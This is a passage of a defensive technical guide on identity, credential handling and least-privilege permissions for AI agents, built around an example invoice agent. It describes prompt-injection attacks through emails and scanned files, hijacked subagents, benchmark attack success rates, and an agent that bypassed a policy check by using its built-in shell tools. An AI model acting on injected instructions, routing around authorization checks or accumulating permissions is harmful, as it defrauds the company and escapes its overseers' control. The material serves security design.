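Removal can also be incomplete if a company only blocks sign-in, because the account and its permissions remain in each application, and anyone who reopens the account can use them. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), an older standard, lets a company create and delete accounts in many applications automatically. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SCIM among the standards that could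 be used for agents.

SSO verifies only the caller's identity, even when every connection passes through it. The login service would issue the same access token to the invoice agent whether or not the agent had just read a fraudster's email. A company that reports its agents are "behind SSO" has given useful information about how they sign in, but little about what they do afterwards.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

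Entra ID is Microsoft's login service for organisations, and Agent ID extends it to agents. Microsoft lists Agent ID as generally available, and *General Availability* (2026), a copy of its release notes, dates this to April 2026. Some related features are still in preview.

A blueprint is a template for agents of one type. An agent identity is the account of a single agent, created from a blueprint, and it carries that agent's permissions. An agent user account is optional and resembles an employee's account, with a mailbox, a calendar and access to chat. A company might want one for agents like BNY's "digital employees". The invoice agent works from a shared mailbox, so it probably doesn't need one.

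An agent identity has permissions but no password or key of its own. According to Microsoft, administrators configure the credentials on the blueprint, and every agent created from it signs in with them. Compass Security tried to add credentials to an individual agent identity, but the system didn't allow it. Anyone who obtains the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as any agent created from it.

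This affects how a company should group its agents. The invoice agent can request a change to a supplier's bank details but can't make it. A separate program does that after a person approves the request. If the company created both identities from the same blueprint, one leaked credential could let a thief both request and make the change. Separate blueprints would prevent that. One advantage of a shared blueprint is that, in an emergency, disabling it stops all its agents from signing in.

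A blueprint can also belong to a software vendor, whose customers use it to create agents in their own systems. The vendor keeps the credentials, so an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems can also get into the customers' systems. Compass advises companies to check the publisher, purpose and requested permissions before accepting such a blueprint, and not to give it high-impact permissions without a clear need.

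The people who can change a blueprint matter as much as the credentials. Compass ran roughly 460 tests of who could change what, and only 60 attempts succeeded. But a blueprint's owner could make every change Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding new credentials, and so could two administrator roles. An owner may be an ordinary developer whose account is much less protected than an administrator's. entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that any user in the organisation can create a blueprint if a particular setting is on, so administrators should know whether it is.

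Microsoft warns against using a client secret, essentially a password for a program, as the blueprint's credential in production. It prefers a managed identity, where the cloud platform stores the credential and replaces it automatically, so developers have no password to paste into a file.

Microsoft blocks agents from holding certain roles and permissions. For example, an agent can't become a Global Administrator or receive permission to modify every user account, even if an administrator tries to grant it. This helps prevent careless grants of access.

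Microsoft's system blocks some permissions from being assigned to agent identities, but a company can't assume that the permissions it accepts are safe for an agent. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity, and the system blocked 97 of them. The 944 it accepted included six that Compass classes as dangerous, and some of the accepted permissions have effects similar to blocked ones. Most of the 944 are presumably harmless, so the ratio itself isn't alarming. The tests took about two weeks, and the product changes quickly, so Microsoft may have closed some of these gaps since.

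**Login policies.** Conditional Access, Entra's policy engine, applies the company's rules whenever the login service issues or renews an access token. A rule that blocks agents with a high risk rating does not cover delegated requests. Microsoft explains that the user is the subject of the access token in those requests, so only policies aimed at users apply. entradiff's record shows that Microsoft added sentences to its documentation to clarify this, which suggests that customers had misunderstood it.

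For the invoice agent, a rule aimed at agents would apply at 2 a.m. but not when Ines asks it to search her mail. Microsoft notes that policies for "all users", agent identities or their blueprints don't cover agent user accounts, so an administrator has to select those accounts separately. A company that uses all three kinds of access needs policies for all three, and should test each policy with a sign-in that it ought to refuse.

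Conditional Access also has no effect on an agent that reaches a service with an API key, a fixed password that the service issues to programs. The policies apply when an agent requests an access token from Entra, and an agent using an API key never does. Microsoft also logs delegated sign-ins differently, recording them among the user's own non-interactive sign-ins.

Each agent identity has a sponsor, a person who is responsible for it. Microsoft has added workflows that notify managers and transfer the sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a point where application access is weak. According to entradiff, sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, which is sensible because they may not be technical. A policy still in preview deals with forgotten agents by notifying their owners after 60 days without activity, disabling the identity after 90 days and deleting it after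 455. Because the policy relies on inactivity, it wouldn't catch a forgotten agent that still runs every night.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

An agent's credentials pass through more places than an employee's password does. According to NIST, people leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, often because a long-lived key was the quickest way to get a prototype running. A company should assume that some credentials will leak, and should limit what a thief could do with them.

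The simplest measure is to use credentials that expire quickly. An access token that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in yesterday's log, whereas an API key may work for years. Short lifetimes are less disruptive for an agent than for an employee who has to sign in again each time, because the harness can renew the agent's access tokens automatically.

Five minutes is still long enough for a thief watching in real time to use a stolen access token. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by binding the token to a private key that the agent's software holds and never sends to anyone. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the software signs a proof with the private key for each request. The service checks the proof against the fingerprint, so a copied token fails without the private key. A thief who takes over the machine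 that holds the key can still make valid requests.

Credentials should also become narrower each time one program passes work to another. Suppose the invoice agent passes a scanned bill to a second agent that reads handwriting. The second agent needs to open one attachment for a few minutes. If the invoice agent shares its own access token, the second agent can also write to the ledger, and so can anyone who tricks it with text hidden in the scan. The login service should instead issue a new token that covers only that attachment and that the second agent cannot widen.

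However, when a server refuses a request because the access token lacks a scope, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a program acting for a user request a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. This is convenient for a person who can see what the program is requesting, but a persistent agent could, over months, accumulate every scope it had ever requested. Programs acting on their own behalf may abandon the request instead. The invoice agent's harness should do that and notify an administrator.

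### Keeping secrets where the model can't read them

Anything in the model's input can end up in its output. If a developer puts the ledger's API key in the agent's instructions, text in a supplier's email might cause the model to include the key in a reply. By then, the harness may also have saved copies in its conversation history and memory. The remedy is a broker, also known as a vault, which is a program outside the model that stores credentials and attaches them to requests. The model specifies "the ledger" by name and never receives the key.

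*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a broker of this kind on 27 September 2026. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes the product they tested. In Corvic's design, an agent's code runs in a closed-off environment called a sandbox and receives a list of connectors, one for each outside service. When the code sends a request to a connector's registered address, a vault adds the credential once the code can no longer read the request.

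The team ran two experiments, one with a single connector for FRED, a service that publishes economic data, and one with a single connector for GitHub, where programmers store code. The test code searched the places where programs usually keep secrets, including its environment variables and 12 common file locations. It also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the credential to a request for the wrong address. A sandbox with no network connection would pass all these tests, so the team also required an authenticated request to GitHub to succeed.

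All 16 probes had the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded, and the team found no credential in the sandbox or in the echoed requests. The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the failure doesn't affect the 16 out of 16 because the team scored working connections separately from security.

The experiments show that the design can keep a key out of an agent's reach under ordinary conditions, but they are weaker evidence that it would withstand attacks. The product's own makers ran a fixed list of sixteen probes, with no attacker steering a model. They didn't test whether a redirect from a permitted address could carry the credential elsewhere, and an outside tester could try much more.

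Kenney and colleagues' most useful result may be that the vault leaves most of the risk from excessive permissions in place. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, using their own judgement on a scale of up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because storing a key in the vault doesn't change what the key can do, such as write to the ledger.

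### Assuming the model is already under attack

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask what the attacker could do with the agent's credentials. Their firm, VotalAI, sells LLM Shield, a product that follows the principles they recommend.

They derive eight requirements from this assumption. Some are the measures above: short lifetimes, binding to a holder, and narrowing at each step. The company must also be able to trace every permission back to a person who granted it, replace keys automatically, withdraw access promptly and keep a tamper-evident record. They give most weight to the last requirement, that software outside the model makes every decision about access. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the model would also control those decisions.

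Dantuluri and Sundi then checked four widely used tools for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, and MCP's authorization rules met some of them, mostly in part. None of the first three is presented as an authorization system, so this is less a defect than work the company has to do itself. If a developer builds the invoice agent on one of them and adds nothing, the agent's only limits will be its instructions and whatever the ledger enforces.

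Many MCP servers appear to fall short of even the protocol's partial rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each server used it.

To show that the requirements are achievable, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower credential at each delegation, ties it to the agent that receives it, and checks every tool call. The broker stopped all four kinds of attack that had succeeded against a typical setup, including the use of a stolen credential and the takeover of a subordinate agent. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared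 with the seconds a model may take to respond.

In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked subordinate agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions without the broker and an average of 1.5 with it. The 8,100 figure follows from the setup, in which every agent shared one credential that allowed every action, and the 1.5 is the average size of the delegated tasks. The test does show that, with the broker, the hijacked agent's reach depended on its task and not on how many systems the company had. Few real companies would start with a credential as broad as the shared one, so most should expect a smaller improvement.

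One attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, in which the thief stole the agent's credential and could also impersonate its software. They left tests with a live model for later. An agent "confined to its task" can still do harm if that task is writing to the ledger.

### Withdrawing access

Disabling an agent's identity at the login service may not stop it immediately. The agent can't get new access tokens, but it may already hold valid ones. Many services check access tokens offline, which means they verify the login service's signature and the expiry time but don't check whether the token has been revoked. Such a service may accept a one-hour token for up to an hour after it is revoked, and issuing five-minute tokens instead cuts that maximum to five minutes.

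At its usual pace, the invoice agent would make up to 150 more tool calls in the 60 minutes and write 15 more ledger entries, worth almost €75,000 in total if each were just under the €5,000 approval threshold. In five minutes it would make 12 or 13 calls and complete about one invoice. These figures are illustrative, and a thief with a copy of the access token could act faster than the agent. The shorter lifetime means 96 renewals per service in an eight-hour day instead of eight, which is a trivial load.

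The service can also check each access token online with the login service as it arrives. At the invoice agent's 1,200 calls a day, this would add little load, but the ledger would reject the agent's requests whenever the login service was down. Microsoft offers a compromise called Continuous Access Evaluation, which can make certain events, such as disabling an account, take effect in near real time. Only some services support it, so the company has to find out whether its ledger does.

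Whoever stops the agent must also withdraw its refresh tokens, or it may be able to obtain new access tokens. API keys must be replaced at each service that issued them, because the login service does not control them. If the agent works under delegated access, the administrator should withdraw its permission to act for Ines but leave her account alone, so that she can still sign in and help to sort out the ledger. If the agent shares a blueprint with other agents, disabling the blueprint is faster than finding the right agent, but it stops the others too. According to entradiff, disabling a blueprint that several organisations use can also break agents at the other organisations.

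Stopping the harness ends the agent's own activity at once and is usually the first thing to do, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the credentials. The company should rehearse both stopping the harness and revoking the credentials, and measure how long the ledger keeps accepting the agent's last access token after revocation.

### Settled standards and drafts

Vendors often describe their identity features by the standards they support, some of which are unfinished. Drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, may change or lapse.

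| Standard | What it offers an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and its Token Exchange extension | Delegated requests like Ines's | Settled |
| DPoP | Access tokens bound to their holder | Settled |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for one precisely described action | Settled |
| MCP authorization | Access tokens for an agent's tools | Published, revised in July 2026; optional, and built on the draft of OAuth 2.1 |
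| Transaction Tokens | A record of one job that travels between internal services | Draft, with agreement in the working group |
| Identity-assertion grants | Links between applications that pass through SSO | Working-group draft |

Rich Authorization Requests deserve more use than they seem to get. An ordinary scope might be "write to the ledger". With this standard, the harness could request permission to create one €1,100 entry for a named supplier. The ledger's developers would have to support the standard, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a valid request. If the model supplied the amount, any mistake in it would carry over into the access token.

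Transaction Tokens apply the same idea inside a company's network. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes signed records of who started a job and what it is for, which last minutes or less. Each internal service that handles the job can check the record and detect changes to it. The design covers scheduled jobs with no user, such as the 2 a.m. comparison, and the working group aims to submit it for final approval in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for agents, but it is an individual's draft and much further from approval.

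The identity-assertion grant is less advanced. The version by Parecki and colleagues from 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November unless a newer one replaced it. A company can reasonably buy a product that uses the grant, provided the product can fall back on ordinary OAuth. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a tool can comply fully with MCP and have none. For tools that run on the same machine as the agent, the specification leaves the harness to find credentials in its environment.

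NIST hopes to turn these pieces into a practical guide with worked examples. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how a company can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need to take. The protocols can carry a narrow permission safely from one system to another, but somebody still has to decide how narrow it should be, and the mail system or database must be able to enforce it.

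## Restricting what the agent can reach in mail, forms and databases

A database can limit an account to certain columns of certain rows. A mail service usually offers only a few broad permissions, and a website may offer nothing narrower than full access to the signed-in user's account. The invoice agent uses all three, so the company can restrict it more tightly in the database than in mail or on websites. Policy checks in the harness can fill some of the gaps, but a limit inside the mail service or database protects more because it also applies to a thief who uses the agent's credentials outside the harness.

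Access also tends to grow after deployment. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than the fixes require because redesigning the role would take longer. Microsoft recommends limiting the resources, data and operations each role covers.

### Mail

Reading, drafting and sending mail carry different risks, but the large mail services don't give each its own permission. In Microsoft 365, programs access mail through an interface called Microsoft Graph, where `Mail.Read` permits reading and `Mail.Send` permits sending. No permission covers only drafts, so a program that saves them needs `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also lets it edit and delete messages but not send them. In Gmail, the scope closest to a drafts-only permission is `gmail.compose`, which also permits sending.

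The invoice agent should draft replies but never send or delete anything, and neither service offers that combination. The simplest solution is for the agent to save each draft outside the mailbox, in a small internal application where a clerk can pick it up. The harness can also keep its own list of processed messages instead of marking them as read. The agent then needs only `Mail.Read`.

Under application access, `Mail.Read` covers every mailbox in the company unless an administrator narrows it, so the invoice agent could read the finance director's mail. In Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, an administrator can narrow it with role-based access control for applications. The administrator registers the agent's identity with Exchange, defines a filter that selects only the shared invoice mailbox, and assigns the agent a mail-reading role limited to that mailbox. This feature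 replaces application access policies, which older guides still describe.

Exchange adds the narrow permission to any the agent already has. If someone previously granted the agent `Mail.Read` for the whole company in Entra, it can still read every mailbox, even though the new assignment looks correct. The administrator has to remove the older grant too, then test the restriction by having the agent request a message from a mailbox outside the filter. The request should fail once the change takes effect, which may take an hour or two. In Google Workspace, the equivalent mistake is domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act as any user in the company. Having the invoice mailbox's own account authorise the agent is safer.

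Some agents have to send mail, for instance to confirm that an invoice has arrived. Without a filter, `Mail.Send` under application access lets a program send as anyone in the company, including the finance director. The filter limits which mailbox the agent can send from but doesn't restrict the recipients, so an administrator can also add a mail server rule that rejects messages from the agent's mailbox to any address outside an approved list.

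The harness can also fill in the recipient, using the address in the supplier's record. If the sending tool has no recipient field, the model can't choose the wrong recipient. The harness shouldn't copy the reply address from the incoming message, because whoever wrote that message chose the address. These measures don't restrict what the agent writes, so it could still tell one supplier what another charges.

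### Web forms

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. If Ines, the accounts clerk, signs in to the supplier portal and lets the agent control her browser, the agent can open every page she can. It can submit a bill, and may also be able to change the company's contact address or add a new user. An ordinary browser session has no scopes to narrow, and the same browser may be signed in to other websites.

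Useful rules for what a browser agent does on the screen are hard to write because the agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule against clicking a certain spot stops working when the page layout changes. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point to ceLLMate, a research system that applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks, submitting a form sends a request to a particular address with named fields, so a rule can allow the request that submits a bill and block the one that adds a user. However, the website's developers have to explain what each request does, and the owner of a supplier portal, for example, may have little reason to help.

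The company has several alternatives to lending the agent a clerk's session.

| Access to the portal | What the agent can do there | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's browser session | Anything the clerk can do | Nothing extra |
| A browser session under a dedicated account | Anything that account's role permits | A portal with a suitably narrow role |
| A fixed field template | Supply values for a few fields of one form | A script, which somebody must update when the form changes |
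| A narrow programming interface | Submit a bill and check its status | A portal that offers one |

With a fixed field template, the model outputs the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and order number as separate values. An ordinary script then opens the form and types them in. Only the script holds the session cookie and controls the browser, so the model cannot open the settings page.

Like the older form-filling robots, a template breaks when somebody redesigns the form. That is tolerable because a broken template stops with an error message, whereas an agent would improvise. The invoice agent's ability to adapt is useful for reading invoices that all look different, but it adds little when filling in the same form 120 times a day (an illustrative figure, like the others for this agent). Unless the portal has a programming interface, a template combined with a dedicated account is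 probably the best choice.

### Databases

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has most of the tools a company needs to restrict an agent, and its main competitors have similar ones. A role is an account with its own permissions, and a new role starts with almost no access. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, so a view of the suppliers can leave out their bank details. Row-level security can hide individual rows from the agent, such as any salary payments in the ledger.

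The following commands set up a role for the invoice agent. The administrator must already have created the tables and the `supplier_directory` view.

```sql
CREATE ROLE invoice_agent LOGIN;

-- Supplier names and terms, without bank details
GRANT SELECT ON supplier_directory TO invoice_agent;

-- Past supplier invoices, without salaries
GRANT SELECT ON ledger TO invoice_agent;
ALTER TABLE ledger ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
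CREATE POLICY invoices_only ON ledger
  FOR SELECT TO invoice_agent
  USING (entry_type = 'supplier_invoice');

-- New entries and requests, for another program to check
GRANT INSERT (supplier_id, invoice_no, order_no, amount)
  ON proposed_entries TO invoice_agent;
GRANT INSERT (supplier_id, new_account)
  ON bank_change_requests TO invoice_agent;
```

The agent can't write to the ledger. It adds rows to a staging table, `proposed_entries`. A separate posting program, which has its own database role, checks each row and copies it to the ledger. The program posts invoices of up to €5,000 immediately and holds larger ones for approval. A thief with the agent's password could fill the staging table with rubbish, but every row would still have to pass the posting program's checks.

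The column names in the last two commands matter. If the staging table has an `approved` column and the agent can write to every column, it can add a row that is already approved. Once the administrator enables row-level security on the ledger, PostgreSQL hides every row from ordinary roles that have no policy, so the clerks need policies too.

A stored procedure is an alternative to the staging table. A programmer writes this operation in advance, and it can run with the programmer's permissions instead of the caller's. The agent could so call a procedure named `record_invoice` without write access to the ledger, and the procedure could reject an amount above €5,000 or a repeated invoice number. This is simpler than a staging table, but the entry reaches the ledger immediately. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new procedure by default, so the administrator has to withdraw that permission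 from every role except the agent's.

Whether row rules apply depends on the role running the query. PostgreSQL doesn't apply them to superusers, to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, or normally to the table's owner. Supabase, a hosting service built on PostgreSQL, gives each project a privileged service key for server programs, and the role behind that key has `BYPASSRLS`. If a developer connects the invoice agent with this key because every query then works the first time, the `invoices_only` policy will still be in the database and look correct, but a query that should return only invoices will also return salaries.

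A view can also bypass the row rules by accident. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying tables with the permissions of the person who created it. If an administrator creates a view of the ledger, anyone allowed to use the view may see the salary rows unless the administrator turns on the `security_invoker` option. The company should therefore test the row rules by using the agent's production credential to request a row the agent shouldn't see.

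Together, the agent's permissions look like this.

| System | The agent can | The agent can't |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the shared invoice mailbox | Read other mailboxes; send, edit or delete mail |
| Draft application | Add a draft reply | Send it |
| Supplier portal | Supply five values to a script | Open any other page |
| Database | Read supplier invoices and the supplier directory; propose entries and bank-detail changes | Write to the ledger or supplier records; see bank details or salaries; delete anything |

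### Checking the arguments of each call

Even with these permissions, the agent can propose an entry for any supplier and any amount. An access token with the scope "write ledger" has the same weakness, because the login service issues it before the agent has opened the email, when nobody knows which supplier the invoice will come from. To restrict the agent to that supplier's invoice, something has to compare the tool call with the document the agent has just read, at the time of the call.

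*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, likewise calls for a decision at every tool call. A policy check can make that decision only if it has the right information. For the invoice agent, the check can look up the order number in the purchasing system and compare the supplier and amount with the original order. The model supplies the order number, but the order details come from a system the model can't change. To get a false invoice through, a fraudster would need to know the number of an open order and stay within its amount.

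ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic (2026) presents in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, shows how such a check can work. Suppose the model outputs a call to record an invoice for €1,100. Ordinary code then goes through five stages:

1. It looks for the tool on a list of permitted tools.
2. It compares each restricted argument, such as the supplier, with a list of allowed values.
3. It checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
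4. It looks for an idempotency key, a unique label supplied by the harness that lets the ledger recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
5. It allows the call if every stage has succeeded, and denies it if anything failed or caused an error.

The third stage is worded this way because of a bug in the prototype, which rejected calls if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Any comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so a call with an amount of NaN went through. The corrected code allows a call only if the amount is within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

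The allowed values must come from people or systems that the model can't influence, even indirectly. If the invoice agent could add names to the list of approved suppliers, a fraudster could use an email to get it to add their name, and their invoice would then pass the check.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a fixed set. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tool's developer ran these tests and they were small, but the check is simple enough for an outsider to inspect fairly easily.

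Such checks are more important because models differ so much in what they will attempt. Mellafe Zuvic gave 27 models malicious instructions disguised as part of their task. The cheaper models, which a company might choose for routine work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for the flagship models. But when Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models in eight scenarios in *aiAuthZ*, the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Refusal rates across the 15 models ranged from 38 to 100 percent. Both studies counted attempts in test environments, with no real money involved.

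Kodathala's own system, also called aiAuthZ, runs the check on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Kodathala tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with instructions planted in some of the material. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but also one legitimate payment, the first to a new payee. A list of known payees can't distinguish a new supplier from a fraudster, so the harness should refer payments to unknown payees to a person instead of rejecting them.

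A policy check covers only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent products whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the check never ran. The invoice agent's developer should therefore remove every general-purpose tool that came with the harness. Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over many acceptable calls, so limits on running totals are needed too.

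### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library that already contains the agent loop and the code for running tools. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe.

All three let the developer choose which tools the model can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. They may check the form of a value, for example that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but a fraudster's account number would pass that check. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's standard code ran a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, while ScopeGate denied the same call. The audit of Stripe's toolkit covered only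 its public code, and Stripe's servers may perform further checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in authorisation when they tested LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They note that an independent audit of a partly different set of frameworks reached the same conclusion. That audit, *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), compared LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. These frameworks support tool restrictions or approvals, which take effect only after the developer configures them and connects them to the application. Where Lazer, Gupta and colleagues had done so, explicit authorisation blocked specific unauthorised operations.

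Many developers seem to write a rule in the agent's instructions without adding a control to enforce it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load at the start of a job. In those files, 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. A company can check its own agent in an afternoon by looking for the permission or line of code that enforces each prohibition in the instructions.

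### Why least privilege is hard to compute for an agent

The permissions above are feasible because the invoice agent does one job. A general office assistant might summarise a report in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. Permissions that cover all its possible jobs will be far too wide for each one.

Unlike with a script, nobody can work out which permissions the assistant needs by reading its code. The closest thing to a specification is the user's request, which is often vague.

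Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where programmers track their work.) The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and have no other access to GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should change. The harness could erase the agent's context and work out the permissions again, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If the harness keeps the context, it has to work out the new permissions while the context contains text from outsiders.

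The agent might also discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and need to open that one too. What the agent reads can legitimately change what it needs to do, but attackers can also use what it reads to change what it does. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. In one, a model writes detailed rules for each task and revises them along the way. The other predicts a set of broad permissions before the task starts.

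### Progent: writing rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool and its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy, applying the prohibitions first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

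As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the policy, and these proposals are risky because the model may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies mathematically. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* didn't already allow. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison, so no model is involved in this step. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policies. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of the changes were expansions.

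Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every policy expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Even so, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent in AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent in ASB, another benchmark. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it sees any outside text. With that policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. No AgentDojo attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies.

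Restrictions can keep an agent from finishing its tasks, and how often this happens depends heavily on the test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the completion rates from Progent's revised evaluation, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an independent rerun with a much smaller model.

| AgentDojo test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
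|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers, with GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| Independent rerun, with Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | Not reported | 45.2% → 27.1% |

In the developers' test, the agent finished more tasks under attack with Progent than without it, presumably because blocked attacks no longer diverted it. In the rerun it finished far fewer, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The small model also had to write the policies, and a poor policy blocks useful calls. The rerun used only eight tasks from each of three areas, so its exact figures deserve little weight. An attack designed to fool the policy-writing model did no better than the standard one, but it may just have been a weak attack.

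Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give a better reason to doubt the developers' completion rates. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so a policy written at the start usually suffices. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning, with an average of 33 tools per task instead of AgentDojo's 20, and added helpful third-party instructions that the agent has to follow. Task completion under Progent fell sharply, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools. They conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real deployment.

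Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also can't protect an agent that works by clicking on a screen. It can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, either. For example, if an agent may buy from any of three shops, a dishonest review can still steer it to the worst one.

Progent assumes that a trustworthy user states the task, but the invoice agent starts work when an email arrives from outside. If a model wrote the policy from that email, a fraudulent sender could influence the rules. The harness should instead start from a fixed policy that permits one entry for any known supplier. Once the purchasing system has confirmed the order, the harness can narrow the policy to that supplier. Progent supports such fixed policies, and later updates can't override them. In the ASB test, hand-written rules reduced successful attacks to zero, so a company whose agent repeats one job has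 good reason to write the rules by hand.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the second approach with 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model, which runs on a company's own hardware, to predict these permissions from the task description, using 500 tasks for training and the other 100 for testing.

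The full design has three layers. A role ceiling removes permissions that a department never uses. The trained classifier then removes those that the task doesn't seem to need. Finally, fixed prohibitions prevent the agent from holding dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The baseline was an agent with all 15 permissions. Noyan weighted a high-risk permission three times as heavily as a low-risk one.

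| Layers in use | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4 percent figure is the share of permissions removed. Every task in the test was legitimate, so the study doesn't show how many attacks the design would stop. The figure also counts as a success any removal of a permission the task needed, and two such mistakes account for the entire 0.2-point gain from combining the ceiling with the classifier. Few companies would give an agent all 15 permissions to begin with. The role ceiling is a more realistic starting point, and the classifier still removed 78 percent of the permissions the ceiling allowed.

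The design isn't ready to enforce permissions by itself. Noyan decided in advance that it should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90, but no setting achieved both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left only 11 percent of tasks without a needed permission at the standard setting, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model.

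The prohibitions made no difference in the main test because the classifier never allowed a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the prohibitions lowered the ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but also blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would have used only one permission of the pair. A policy check that runs only when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these refusals, although Noyan hasn't tested that version.

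A single permission, reading the database, accounted for 34 percent of the remaining excess by weight. The classifier has to grant or withhold access to the whole database, whether the task involves a price list or the payroll. Noyan proposes dividing this permission by how sensitive the data is, which a company can already do with separate roles and views.

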